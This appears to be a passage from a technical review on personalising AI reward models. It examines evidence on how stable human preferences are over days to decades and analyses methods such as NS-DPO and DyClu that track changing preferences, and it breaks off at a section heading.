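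Harry and colleagues also sorted the posts into six psychological types and found that 94.7% of users had posts of at least two types, while 50.7% had posts of three. These figures are close to what chance would give. If each post were equally likely to be of any type, 97% of users would have posts of at least two types and 56% would have posts of three.

Researchers could measure these profiles perfectly and still not know which AI responses people prefer, because the profiles describe only how people come across in writing. For example, an anxious user and a confident one may want the same answer to a tax question.

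### Reward models and the user's state

Harry and colleagues also tested whether a description of the user changes the score a reward model gives a response. They used 127 questions, with one response to each, and three existing reward models. Each model scored every response once with no information about the user and once with each of six psychological profiles. The table shows how much the profiles changed the scores, in standard deviations.

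| Reward model | Distressed, vulnerable user | Driven, assertive user | Range across all six profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | +0.76 | +0.31 | +0.31 to +0.77 |
| DeBERTa | −1.08 | −1.11 | −1.16 to −0.89 |
| Skywork | −1.12 | −1.02 | −1.12 to −1.02 |

Harry and colleagues found that adding any user profile raised ArmoRM's scores and lowered those of the other two models. Most of the effect evidently comes from adding a profile at all, perhaps because the extra text is unlike the prompts on which the models were trained. The paper emphasises that one model favours vulnerable users and another penalises them, but Skywork's scores hardly vary with the kind of user, and ArmoRM's vary somewhat more.

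They also argue that a response should get the same score whoever the user is. This is hard to reconcile with their view that an anxious user may need reassurance when a confident one needs practical steps. If that view is right, a good reward model should score the same response differently for the two users. The real problem is that the models' scores change in different directions. The experiment can't show which model is right, because no users judged the responses.

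### The same people on different tasks

A few studies have looked at the same people's preferences across several tasks involving AI. The largest, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), analysed the scores that 1,396 PRISM participants gave to 29,347 responses. Participants had a median of six conversations each, some about their values, some about a controversial topic, and the rest about anything they liked.

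People differed in how much weight they gave to several features of a response, especially its length, and these differences carried over from one conversation to another. Those who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave less weight to length when they scored responses. A person's taste in length was partly the same on different subjects, which is evidence against the claim that preferences depend entirely on context.

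But these stable differences were of little practical use. Personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of the whole population. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that six conversations were too few to estimate a person's weights well, so the small gain doesn't show that people lack stable preferences.

Stated values may last longer than momentary wants, but grouping people by those values may reveal little about the length, format or wording they want. In the same study, participants who said that a quality such as factuality was important favoured AI models that other people saw as strong on it, but they didn't favour responses that scored higher on measures of the same quality calculated from the text.

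Other studies found preferences that carried over less well. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants first read advice from three AI advisors. One matched a participant's decisions, another matched their reasoning, and the third matched both. Participants then chose advisors for new tasks, such as allocating money to charities and screening job applications. They shifted towards advisors that matched their decisions, and their earlier preference for matching reasoning over matching decisions weakened. People may care more about the decision itself when handing over a task than when just reading advice. But both the tasks and the advisors' roles changed, so it is hard to tell which change mattered.

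*Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) studies interfaces that an AI system generates while asking users what they want. Over three sessions, participants were no more likely to reuse their own earlier design choices than expected from a shuffled comparison. This is only weak evidence that their tastes changed, because each session involved a different task and people almost never faced the same choice twice. Their preferences about how the system should question them were more consistent.

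None of these studies fully separates context dependence from noise. A study could do so by asking people to choose between blunt and gentle comments on both code and essays, then asking again about both a week later.

### Rewards that take the situation into account

Defenders of preference groups can reply that a reward function may take the situation as an input. Group g's reward can be written as

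r_g(x, c, y)

where x is the prompt, y is the response and c is any other information about the context, such as the time of day or whether the user is at work. One function can then cover any variation that a group's members share, even when the prompt doesn't reveal the situation.

The ICC can't show whether this solution will work, because it treats all variation within people the same. Harry and Feng separate shared responses to a situation from responses specific to one person. The table shows two hypothetical populations, both with an ICC of 0.27.

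| Source of variation, or what a model can explain | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable differences between people | 27% | 27% |
| Shared responses to the situation | 50% | 3% |
| Personal responses to the situation | 3% | 50% |
| Error | 20% | 20% |
| Most that fixed profiles can explain | 27% | 27% |
| Most that fixed profiles and shared responses can explain | 77% | 30% |
| Most that a model with personal responses can explain | 80% | 80% |

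Adding the situation to the reward function solves nearly the whole problem in the first population, but it helps very little in the second unless the system also learns how each person responds to it.

Some features of a situation seem to affect most people's preferences similarly, while others affect some groups more than others. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), the effort of writing an email was the main influence on whether people wanted AI help, regardless of their experience with AI or how many emails they handled. People also preferred help with routine emails over unfamiliar ones, but the strength of this preference varied more between groups. The correlation between an email being routine and wanting help was 0.217 among experienced AI users and 0.298 among infrequent users. One reward function could represent the effect of effort for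 everyone, but the effect of email type might call for separate groups.

Older research on behaviour suggests that people can differ a lot in how they respond to a change of situation. Fleeson cites reviews in which people's behaviour in one situation correlated with their behaviour in another at no more than about 0.3 to 0.4. If everyone talked less in a seminar than at a party by about the same amount, the most talkative people at the party would still be the most talkative in the seminar, and the correlation would stay high. Measurement error also lowers these correlations, so they don't show how much of the variation comes from differences in how people respond.

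Groups can capture some personal responses if enough people share them, but the number of groups needed may grow quickly with the number of situations. Suppose people prefer either blunt or gentle comments in each of five situations. If these preferences are unrelated, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and 1,000 annotators would average about 31 per group. With ten situations there would be 1,024 combinations, or about one annotator for each. Fewer groups would be needed if a preference in one situation helped predict preferences in others.

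Developers could instead assign each person to a separate group for each situation. They would then need only two reward models per situation, but they would have to collect comparisons from each user in every situation. If 20 comparisons were enough to assign someone to a group in one situation, five situations would take 100.

Harry and Feng prove a related limit for simulated people. They assume that a system describes each person with a fixed profile, and that neither the profile nor the choice of context reveals how that person differs from similar people in a given situation. Under these assumptions, plus some technical conditions, no language model can reproduce those differences, however large the model or detailed the profile. A group assignment has the same weakness if it records only what kind of person someone is. But the proof doesn't cover profiles built from a person's own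 behaviour in several situations, and a reward-learning system could collect that information.

The system also has to know what situation the user is in. Bauditz and colleagues distinguish between people's circumstances and how they interpret them. They found that people's behaviour was linked to how they saw the situation, both in standardised group discussions (189 people) and in daily life (1,596 people). In daily life, some of these links changed in strength or reversed depending on where people were, who they were with and what they were doing. Similarly, two users might ask an assistant the same question about a blood test, one because she is frightened and the other because she is curious. Their interpretations are hidden context, which the system would not learn from the prompt or the user's location.

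A group model that takes the situation as an input can represent people who want different things in different situations. It still depends on members of a group responding alike to each situation, on the system recognising the situations that matter to them, and on their pattern of responses lasting over time.

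## How preferences change over weeks, years and decades

The studies of kidney patients and moral dilemmas followed people for days or weeks, which is too short to show how long a preference group stays accurate. In surveys that question the same adults repeatedly over years, values and political opinions change slowly, and most changes in people's answers are temporary. This is the best evidence for durable preference groups, although the surveys cover values and politics rather than AI responses.

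### Everyday preferences before and after planned events

For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people's everyday preferences for 13 weeks to get realistic rates of change for a simulator that writes test conversations for AI models. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, participants rated 52 preferences on a seven-point scale. Some were concrete, such as tastes in food and daily routine, and others concerned values, such as attitudes to risk and planning. The survey data were released with the simulator.

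At each survey, participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks. They listed six preferences it might affect and rated those too. Someone about to start an evening class might list how much she likes quiet nights at home and meeting strangers. At the next survey, she would report whether the class had started and rate the same six preferences again. Including the recurring items, the surveys produced 83,024 ratings.

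Li and colleagues analysed the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had all six ratings from both surveys. They counted an event as changing preferences if between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points, enough to turn a mild dislike into a clear liking. By this test, 17.5% of events changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The result depends heavily on how far a rating must move to count.

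| Smallest move counted | Events that meet the test | Average number of ratings that moved | Average size of those moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 | 1.57 points |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 | 2.60 points |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 | 3.64 points |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 | 4.45 points |

The last two columns cover only events that met the test. The simulator changes two to five preferences at a time, so the test excludes events after which only one rating or all six moved. The 17.5% is therefore not the share of events after which any rating changed.

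Li and colleagues also did not subtract a baseline for noise, so their 17.5% result is not the share of events that changed someone's preferences. If noise alone gave each rating a 13% chance of moving three points or more, independently of the others, 17.5% of events would meet the test even if nobody's preferences had changed. If that chance were 8%, noise would account for about 8% of events, or nearly half of the result.

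Independent noise at the 13% rate would move an average of about 2.2 ratings in each event that met the test. The actual average was 2.61, which hints that more than independent noise was involved. Events may have shifted several related preferences together, as Li and colleagues assume, but a few participants who rated everything erratically would produce the same clustering.

Li and colleagues left delayed and cancelled events out of their main estimate, but the cancelled events could supply the missing baseline. A participant whose evening class was cancelled still rated the same six preferences twice, without the experience in between. If, say, 12% of cancelled events met the test, only about 5.5 of the 17.5 percentage points could be attributed to experiencing the events. The comparison would be imperfect because people who cancel plans may differ from people who keep them, and a cancellation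 can itself change what someone wants.

A second rating soon after an event also can't show whether a change lasts. Later surveys can help, because participants kept rating the preferences linked to earlier events. The 52 recurring items are even more useful, because they have seven rounds of ratings and Heise's method needs only three. Li and colleagues used the event ratings to set the simulator's rate and size of change, and they offer the recurring ratings to other researchers for studying stability.

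All but one of the participants were under 40, 87.5% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, and 86.9% reported jobs in data annotation or AI training. This makes the results hard to apply to the general public. It matters less for reward learning, because people in these jobs supply many of the judgements that developers use to train reward models.

### Values over years and decades

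Psychologists use "values" to mean abstract ideals that people consider important, such as security, achievement or helping others. Several long-term studies support the idea that groups of users based on values would last longer than groups based on everyday tastes.

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* reports how a Dutch panel rated nine values between 2008 and 2020. People's scores in consecutive surveys, one to three years apart, correlated at about 0.53 on average. Over the full twelve years, the correlation was 0.44. The small difference between these correlations suggests that values change slowly, though neither correlation is high.

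The logic of Heise's method gives a rough estimate of the underlying stability, if the rate of real change is steady:

correlation after t years = reliability × (stability per year)ᵗ

The surveys were two years apart on average. Correlations of 0.53 after two years and 0.44 after twelve imply a stability of about 0.98 per year and a reliability of about 0.55. People's true values would then correlate at about 0.8 over twelve years (0.44 / 0.55).

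Suppose a developer splits people into two equal groups by how much they value security. If the scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.8 over twelve years, about 80% of people still belong in the same group at the end. But a single survey with a reliability of 0.55 would put about 23% of people in the wrong group at the start. Measuring values more accurately would therefore help at least as much as preventing twelve years of change.

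Other studies found higher correlations. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues) surveyed 270 people who were 20 to 28 at the start. Their values correlated at 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four, which suggests that values become more settled during this period. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) found that the priorities of 3,962 New Zealanders were highly stable over three years. The exception was that the stability of women's conservation values, such as security and tradition, peaked at age 50 and then declined.

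Stable answers could reflect people's fixed ideas about themselves rather than stable values. Reports from other people can help check this. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that informants' reports of a person's values were as stable over three years as the person's own. Informants can also hold on to an outdated impression, but this result makes it less likely that people's answers are stable only because they repeat a favoured description of themselves.

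Values also change in ways that everyone shares, which correlations do not show. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu et al., 2023) used two German panels covering 18 and 26 years and found that all the values it studied kept changing up to age 40. Concern for others and conservation values became more important, while success and power became less so. If a whole group changes in this way, refitting its reward model is enough. In the general German population, however, conservation values and the importance of success and power changed differently for people with and without a university education, so groups that began with similar values could come to differ.

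### Risk and patience

Economists have studied in great detail how stable people's attitudes to risk are. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures* draws on 33 panels and 74,264 retest correlations, which vary widely and mostly come from relatively short intervals. In a small clinical study, *Valuation in major depression is intact and stable in a non-learning environment*, risk preferences correlated between visits at 0.57 on average for people without a psychiatric diagnosis and 0.54 for people with major depression. These correlations would support a loose grouping, but many people near the border would change groups on a retest.

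A person's choices about rewards can reverse as a date approaches, even though nothing about her has changed. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Kanwal and Tran describe this pull towards immediate rewards as a common cause of procrastination. A student might tell an assistant on Sunday to make her write her own essay, then ask it on Thursday night to write the essay for her. If she does this every week, her preferences are varying with context rather than changing lastingly, and a system that recorded only her latest request would keep moving her between preference groups.

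### Settled positions and updated views

The strongest evidence about lasting change comes from political and social attitudes. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two accounts of why a person's answers to the same question vary. In the active updating model, each answer starts from the previous one:

answer now = previous answer + new influences

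In the settled dispositions model, each answer starts from a fixed personal baseline:

answer now = baseline + temporary influences

New influences have lasting effects if people update their views, but only temporary effects if their views are settled. Suppose someone rates her support for a policy at 2 out of 7 and, two years later, at 6. If she has updated her view, the best prediction for her third answer is 6. If her view is settled and one or both answers differed from it, the best prediction is the average, 4.

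Kiley and Vaisey used this difference to test 183 questions from the General Social Survey, whose panels interviewed the same American adults three times over four years. For each question they fitted

predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

The weight φ (phi) is 0.5 if the first two answers are equally informative, as the settled model predicts, and moves towards 1 if the second is more informative. On most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 of the 183 questions showed no evidence of updating.

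One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant as a result of rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, should have kept the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed evidence of lasting change.

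That figure is probably too low, because some of the people who really changed are already among the 129. If x people really changed, and half of the other 257 − x kept their new answer by chance, then x + (257 − x)/2 = 147. This makes x about 37, or 1.6% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey estimate lasting change at under 1% for most questions and no more than 5% for any. The same correction would roughly double those estimates, but lasting change would still be uncommon over two years.

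Among the exceptions, all six questions about gay rights showed updating, at a time when political leaders were changing their positions. Confidence in the executive branch showed strong updating in the panel during which the president changed, so people may have been judging a different administration by the same standards. Changes in churchgoing, visits to bars and party membership also tended to last, perhaps because other people and institutions help to maintain them. For some questions, updating depended on age. For example, there was no evidence of updating after age 30 in whether people considered themselves liberal or conservative.

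This test can make views look more settled than they are, because noise pushes φ towards 0.5, and it misses any shift shared by everyone, which doesn't affect φ. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), by the same researchers, therefore fits all three answers rather than only predicting the last. Across 536 cases, each a single question in a single panel, the settled model fitted better in 71% and the updating model in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in every panel for only three questions, which concerned reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, since a gun usually stays in the house until someone gets rid of it.

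### Evidence from longer panels

Four years may be too short to detect slow change. In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), the sociologist Philipp Lersch analysed 428 measures from six panels in five countries, some of which ran for decades. He modelled each person's answers as a straight line that could rise or fall over the years. He found strong support for lasting change in adulthood, contrary to the settled model, but the change was small compared with the stable differences between people.

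Much of the disagreement comes from asking whether people change at all, since a large enough study will nearly always detect some change. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues instead measured how much people change. They combined the data from both sides of the debate, covering 609 questions, and divided the variation in answers into three parts.

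| Source of variation | Typical share |
|---|---|
| Stable differences between people | 55–70% |
| Lasting change within people | 3–8% |
| Temporary fluctuation and measurement error | 22–37% |

By their account, Lersch's 428 measures changed by only about 0.07 standard deviations on average over ten years. So the two sides largely agree that most people change a little on most things, and that a new answer is more likely to be a temporary fluctuation than a lasting change of mind.

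Edelmann and colleagues' method can miss some lasting change because it tests for a steady trend. If a person holds a new view for five years and then goes back to the old one, much of that movement counts as fluctuation. The share due to lasting change also usually fell when the researchers dropped the last round of a panel, which means longer studies would find more of it.

The amount of lasting change also varied between people. On more than 80% of the General Social Survey questions, lasting change accounted for a smaller share of the systematic differences among college graduates than among other respondents. For liberal or conservative identity, the share was almost four times as large among people without a degree. Updating everyone's group assignment after the same number of years would therefore be too frequent for some people and too infrequent for others.

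### Life events with a comparison group

Unlike Li and colleagues' analysis of planned events, *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) had a comparison group. It used panels from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to study the larger events of marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. For each event, it compared the change in people's answers to political questions with the change over the same period among similar people who had not been through it.

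The events made very little difference. Across 240 pairings of an event with a political question, the median effect was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance alone would produce about 12 statistically significant effects, but there were 43, so some were probably real. The clearest was a shift of 0.08 to 0.10 in answers about immigration after a first job.

Keskintürk estimated a median individual movement of 0.14 on the same scale over the years, and a third of the movements exceeded 0.25. Life events explained little of this. Some of the movement must be noise, and some may be changes in opposite directions that cancel out in an average. If having a child made half of all parents more conservative and the other half less so, Keskintürk's method would find no average effect, even though many parents might need new group assignments. In one sign of such differences, people with little interest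 in politics changed their trust in others by 0.28 after starting work, compared with 0.04 for those with the most interest.

These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because a new job may change someone's taste in breakfast or meetings without changing her politics. They also show why researchers who find a change after an event need to compare it with changes in people who didn't experience the event.

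### What people expect of their own tastes

Asking users how long they expect their preferences to last is an unreliable substitute for this measurement, because people tend to underestimate how much their tastes will change. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin called this projection bias in 2003. In their simplest model, a person's forecast lies between what she wants now and what she will want later. If she rates detailed explanations at 6 today and will rate them at 2 next year, she might predict a 4, correctly expecting a drop but only half as large as the real one.

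In 2013, the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported a related pattern they named the end of history illusion. Adults of all ages said they had changed a good deal over the past ten years but expected to change less over the next ten. In one study, people would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others would pay $80 to see a band now that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

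These comparisons rely on memory. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, remembered change will exceed predicted change even when the predictions are accurate. Asking people for predictions and then following them over time avoids this problem, and the HorizonBench participants provided this kind of data. At the first survey, they predicted their ratings for each of the next six surveys.

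Li and colleagues suggest testing for projection bias by checking whether people's forecasts are flatter than their later ratings. But noise alone could produce that result. Someone with a steady preference of 5 might predict 5 every time and then report 5, 6, 4 and 5. Her forecasts would be flatter than her ratings even though she predicted her preference correctly. A better test would average the ratings of many people with similar forecasts, which would cancel most of the noise, and check whether the average moved further than they predicted. Even then, twelve weeks of forecasts may be weak evidence of how well people foresee the next ten years.

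### Which preferences could support lasting groups

How long a group assignment stays useful depends largely on the kind of preference behind it.

| Kind of preference | What repeated surveys show | How long a group might last |
|---|---|---|
| Values, religious identity, views on gender roles and civil liberties | Little lasting change relative to the differences between people | Perhaps a decade or more for older adults, less for people in their twenties |
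| Party loyalty and social habits | Changes are uncommon but tend to last | Several years, with occasional checks |
| Opinions on topical issues and confidence in leaders | Views can change when leaders or their positions do | Until the next major public event |
| Satisfaction with life and finances | Among the largest shares of lasting change | Too uncertain to rely on without asking again |
| Everyday tastes, such as food and routine | Many ratings move within two weeks, by an unknown mixture of noise and change | Unknown beyond a few weeks |
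| Length, tone and style of AI responses | Retests cover only days | Unknown |

The first row is a serious challenge to the claim that preferences change too much for fixed groups to stay accurate. If a developer wants an assistant to handle questions about religion or family life differently for people with different values, groups of adults could stay accurate for years. To place people correctly at the start, the developer would need to ask several questions about each value, preferably in more than one survey.

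However, developers mostly collect comparisons of responses, which belong in the last row. Stated values are a poor substitute for these comparisons. In the PRISM data, people who said they cared about factuality did not favour responses that scored higher on it. Developers who group users by their taste in responses would have to find out for themselves how long those groups last, by giving the same users the same comparisons at least three times over a year or more.

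## Reward-learning methods that follow people as they change

A developer who doesn't know how long a group assignment will stay accurate can build a system that keeps updating it. Such a system can give old comparisons less weight, move people between groups, adjust each person's weights on a few shared reward functions, or infer changes from what users say in conversation. Researchers have tested all these approaches mainly on simulated changes. Those tests show whether a method can follow a change, but not how often real people's preferences change.

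### How much of the past to use

Suppose an assistant estimates each month what fraction of the time a user prefers blunt feedback. It has only about three new comparisons each month, so each estimate has a variance of about 0.09, or a typical error of 0.3. Averaging the estimates from the last W months divides that variance by W.

Now suppose her preference for bluntness rises by 0.05 a month. An average of the last W months describes her as she was about W/2 months ago, so it is too low by about 0.05 × W/2. If a is the noise variance for one period and d is the drift per period, the expected squared error is about

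a/W + (dW/2)²

The error is smallest when W is the cube root of 2a/d². Here that is the cube root of 72, or about four months.

| Months averaged | Squared error from noise | Squared error from old data | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.011 | 0.040 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.006 | 0.160 | 0.41 |

If a system uses only the latest month, it will treat noise as change, but if it averages sixteen months, it will keep acting on a preference she has largely abandoned.

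The best window depends on how fast people change, which developers usually don't know. If her preference drifted ten times more slowly, the best window would be about 19 months. The direction of change matters too. If her preference moved up or down by 0.05 at random each month, older answers would stay useful for longer, and the best window would be about ten months.

Pooling a group's comparisons eases this trade-off. With 50 people who share her taste and change with her, the typical error for a single month falls to about 0.04. A system can therefore follow a group much more closely than one person, as long as the members' tastes change together.

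### Giving old comparisons less weight

A window treats a comparison as fully relevant until the day it drops out. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, reduce its weight gradually instead. Their method, NS-DPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. In DPO, the language model's own probabilities imply a score for each response:

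score = τ × log(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model)

Raising a response's score therefore means making the model more likely to produce it. The constant τ controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and penalises improbable picks in the same way as reward-model training. NS-DPO multiplies each penalty by a discount that depends on the comparison's age:

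loss = sum over comparisons of γ^(T − t − 1) × [−log P(chosen over rejected)]

Here T is the present, t is the period in which the annotator made the comparison, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a comparison from the latest period has full weight, one from ten periods earlier has a weight of 0.60, and one from fifty periods earlier, 0.08. As γ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO.

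For a simple average, a discount of γ gives the same noise and average age of data as a window of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) periods. A γ of 0.95 corresponds to a window of 39 periods, and the four-month window in the earlier example corresponds to a γ of 0.6.

Son and colleagues also prove a limit on the method's regret, which is the reward lost by using the trained model instead of the best model for people's current preferences. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

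k × √B × n^(−1/4)

where k is the number of features that determine the reward, n is the number of comparisons, and B is the total distance that people's preferences move over the whole period. The change can be sudden or gradual. With B fixed, it takes sixteen times as many comparisons to halve the limit, whereas four times as many are enough for standard methods when preferences never change.

The guarantee is useful for preferences that change a limited amount, but not for people who never stop changing. The proof assumes that comparisons arrive at a roughly steady rate, so collecting more of them takes more time. If people also keep changing at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to n, and the limit rises as data accumulate. The proof also assumes that developers know B in advance, since they need it to choose γ.

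In a small simulation, preferences stayed the same for 33 periods, shifted over the next 33, then stayed fixed until the end. NS-DPO was more than 80% accurate with any γ from 0.5 to 0.97. A sliding window worked best at 33 periods, the length of the final stable stretch. Longer windows included outdated comparisons, and a window of ten periods reached similar accuracy but took longer to train.

Son and colleagues then trained Llama 2, a language model from 2023, on datasets with artificial changes in preferences. In one test, they gradually replaced Americans' survey answers with those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final answers with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for DPO. Adding the date to each prompt without changing the training method made little difference.

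In another test, one reward model generated the preferences up to a certain period, and a different one generated them afterwards. When the switch was recent and reversed most preferences, NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than DPO. When the two reward models disagreed on 70% of comparisons or fewer, the methods performed about equally well. They also did so when nothing changed, so discounting older comparisons barely reduced accuracy. But this dataset had about 100 comparisons per period, which left plenty of recent data. Discounting would reduce accuracy more for a user who makes three comparisons a month.

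In some tests, Son and colleagues also gave NS-DPO information that developers would not have. For a dataset in which preferences switched from helpfulness to safety, they used the date of the switch to set γ.

NS-DPO discounts old comparisons but trains one model for everybody, so it can follow only changes in the population as a whole. When equal numbers of people swap groups, the discount doesn't help, because the pooled data look the same as before. Developers could apply the discount within each group's reward model, which would help when a whole group changes but not when one member leaves it.

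A comparison's age is also a poor guide to its relevance when preferences depend on context. If a teacher wants short replies during term and long ones in the holidays, her choices from June predict what she wants in September better than her choices from August do.

### Letting people change groups

To follow one person who leaves a group, a system has to change her group assignment. Methods for this come from research on recommendation systems, which choose an item for a user, record her rating, and use it to choose the next item. *Online Clustering of Bandits* (Gentile, Li and Zappella, 2014) describes an early method that starts by linking users to one another and cuts the link between two users once their ratings differ enough. The method never restores a link, so it suits people whose preferences stay the same.

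Li, Wu and Wang (2020), in *Unifying Clustered and Non-stationary Bandits*, allow people to change. Their algorithm, DyClu, keeps a current record of each user's ratings and repeats four steps:

1. Choose an item for the user by pooling her current record with all the records that match it. Give some preference to items whose appeal is still uncertain.
2. Compare her rating with the one her record predicts. If noise could explain the difference, add the rating to the record. If not, leave it out and count a misfit.
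3. If misfits make up too large a share of her recent ratings, archive her record and start an empty one.
4. Compare her current record with every other record, including archived ones, and pool it with those that pass a statistical test for having the same preferences.

The threshold in step 3 has to allow for chance. Suppose noise alone makes 5% of ratings misfits, and the developers accept at most a 5% risk of a false alarm in any one check. If the algorithm checks the last 50 ratings, the formula sets the threshold at 22%, so it takes 12 misfits to trigger a change. If the user's preferences change and 60% of her new ratings are misfits, the algorithm will need about 16 new ratings to detect the change. Checking the last 200 ratings would lower the threshold to 14%, so the algorithm could detect subtler changes, but it would take longer to detect this one.

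The archive is useful for people who return to earlier preferences. When the teacher's holiday ends, DyClu still has to detect the change, but it can then match her new ratings to her own record from the previous term or to the record of anyone else who has ever had the same preferences.

Li, Wu and Wang prove that DyClu's total regret has two main parts. The first comes from learning each group's preferences, and would remain even if the system were given every user's group and the times they switched. With equal-sized groups, this part grows with the square root of the number of groups. The second part adds a roughly fixed amount for each stable period in each user's history, because the algorithm has to detect each change and match the user to a group again. Much of this amount depends on how similar the groups are, and that portion quadruples when the distance between them halves.

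DyClu was tested on 100 simulated users who changed abruptly from one set of preferences to another. The table shows total regret, so lower numbers are better. The first row has ten possible sets of preferences, and each stable period lasts between 400 and 2,500 rounds. Each of the other rows changes one condition.

| Condition | System told the groups and changes | DyClu | Detects changes but has no groups | Gentile and colleagues' fixed groups |
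|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting condition | 115 | 853 | 2,432 | 20,274 |
| Stable periods of 200 to 400 rounds | 112 | 3,025 | 10,831 | 39,436 |
| 100 sets of preferences | 873 | 1,958 | 2,549 | 22,280 |
| Twice the noise | 307 | 1,956 | 9,848 | 24,050 |

In all four conditions, fixed groups did slightly worse than a standard method with neither groups nor change detection. Groups helped once the system could also detect changes, but they helped less when there were as many sets of preferences as users.

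DyClu also did best on listening data from the music service Last.fm. To create changes in taste, Li, Wu and Wang spliced together the records of three real listeners and treated them as one person. These changes are unusually easy to detect because each one is a switch from one listener to another.

DyClu would have more trouble with gradual change. Its guarantee assumes that changes are abrupt and large, and that groups are clearly distinct. If a user's preference drifts a little each month, most of her new ratings will look like noise around the old ones. The algorithm will add them to her record, which will slowly mix old and new preferences. Groups of real people may also be less distinct than the guarantee assumes, since even the three built-in groups in Gopinadh and colleagues' simulation overlapped a good deal.

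### The cost of switching

A change in one person's preferences can also worsen recommendations for other people. Until the system detects that she has switched groups, it keeps using her ratings to choose items for her old group. The algorithm in *Learning User Preferences in Non-Stationary Environments* (Huleihel, Pal and Shayevitz, 2021) limits this damage by regularly restarting from scratch.

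Their algorithm divides time into batches. At the start of each batch, it shows everyone the same random items and groups people who agree on enough of them. It then mostly recommends items that a user's group has liked, but occasionally recommends a random one to learn about new items. From time to time, it repeats the grouping test. If a user now belongs to a different group, it stops using her ratings for her old group and leaves her out of group recommendations until the next batch. When the batch ends, it discards all the groups and the ratings behind them.

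Short batches waste time on repeated tests, while long ones give switches more time to do damage. If everyone receives T recommendations, the central part of Huleihel and colleagues' bound on the cost per user can be written as

κ × T/Δ + s × Δ

Here Δ is the length of a batch and κ is the number of poor recommendations that each restart causes. The value of s is 1.5 times the average number of switches per user, divided by the smallest group's share of the population.

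Suppose each restart leads to ten poor recommendations, a tenth of users switch once during 600 recommendations, and the smallest group contains a quarter of all users. Then s is 1.5 × 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.6. With batches of 100, restarts and switches each account for 60 poor recommendations, or 120 in total. The total is 150 with batches of 50 or 200, and 370 with no restarts. These are upper limits, so the actual numbers could be much smaller.

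With the best batch length, the loss is 2 × √(κTs). If the number of switches stays constant while T grows, the loss grows only with the square root of T, so a system that runs 100 times as long loses a tenth as much per recommendation. If people keep switching at a steady rate, s grows in proportion to T and the loss per recommendation never falls. NS-DPO's guarantee fails in the same circumstances. The full bound also includes the loss from extra grouping tests, which depends on whichever user switches most often, so one user who switches often can increase testing for everyone.

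The bound shows how the method scales, but it requires far more testing than most users would accept. For 247 users and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula requires at least 461 test items at every restart, even if every rating matches the user's preferences. If only 80% of ratings do, it requires about 3,600.

Huleihel and colleagues used just ten test items in their experiment with 247 users of the film site MovieLens. They divided each user's history into 15 periods and calculated, for each period, the share of action films among the action and romance films the user rated. They then used these shares to simulate the user's responses, with 100 rounds in each period.

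| Length of batch | Average total reward after 600 rounds |
|---|---|
| 50 | 317 |
| 100 | 326 |
| 200 | 278 |
| 300 | 279 |
| 600 (no restart) | 137 |

The best batch length matched the length of the periods, and restarting more than doubled the reward. But Huleihel and colleagues tested only the restarts in this experiment. They left out the step that detects individual switches, partly because ten neighbours per user were too few to detect switches reliably.

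The experiment is also weak evidence that film tastes change. Each user had rated at least 225 films, so a period could contain as few as 15. Even if all 15 were action or romance films, chance alone would typically shift the share by about 13 percentage points for someone who always liked both genres equally.

Restarting helped even when the simulated preferences never changed, but only when there were few test items. Sorting people once, based on a few items, can put some of them in the wrong group, and without a restart they stay there. With more test items, the initial groups were better and restarting helped less. So an improvement after developers re-sort their users doesn't prove that the users changed, because the re-sorting may have corrected earlier mistakes.

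### Moving weights over a fixed reward basis

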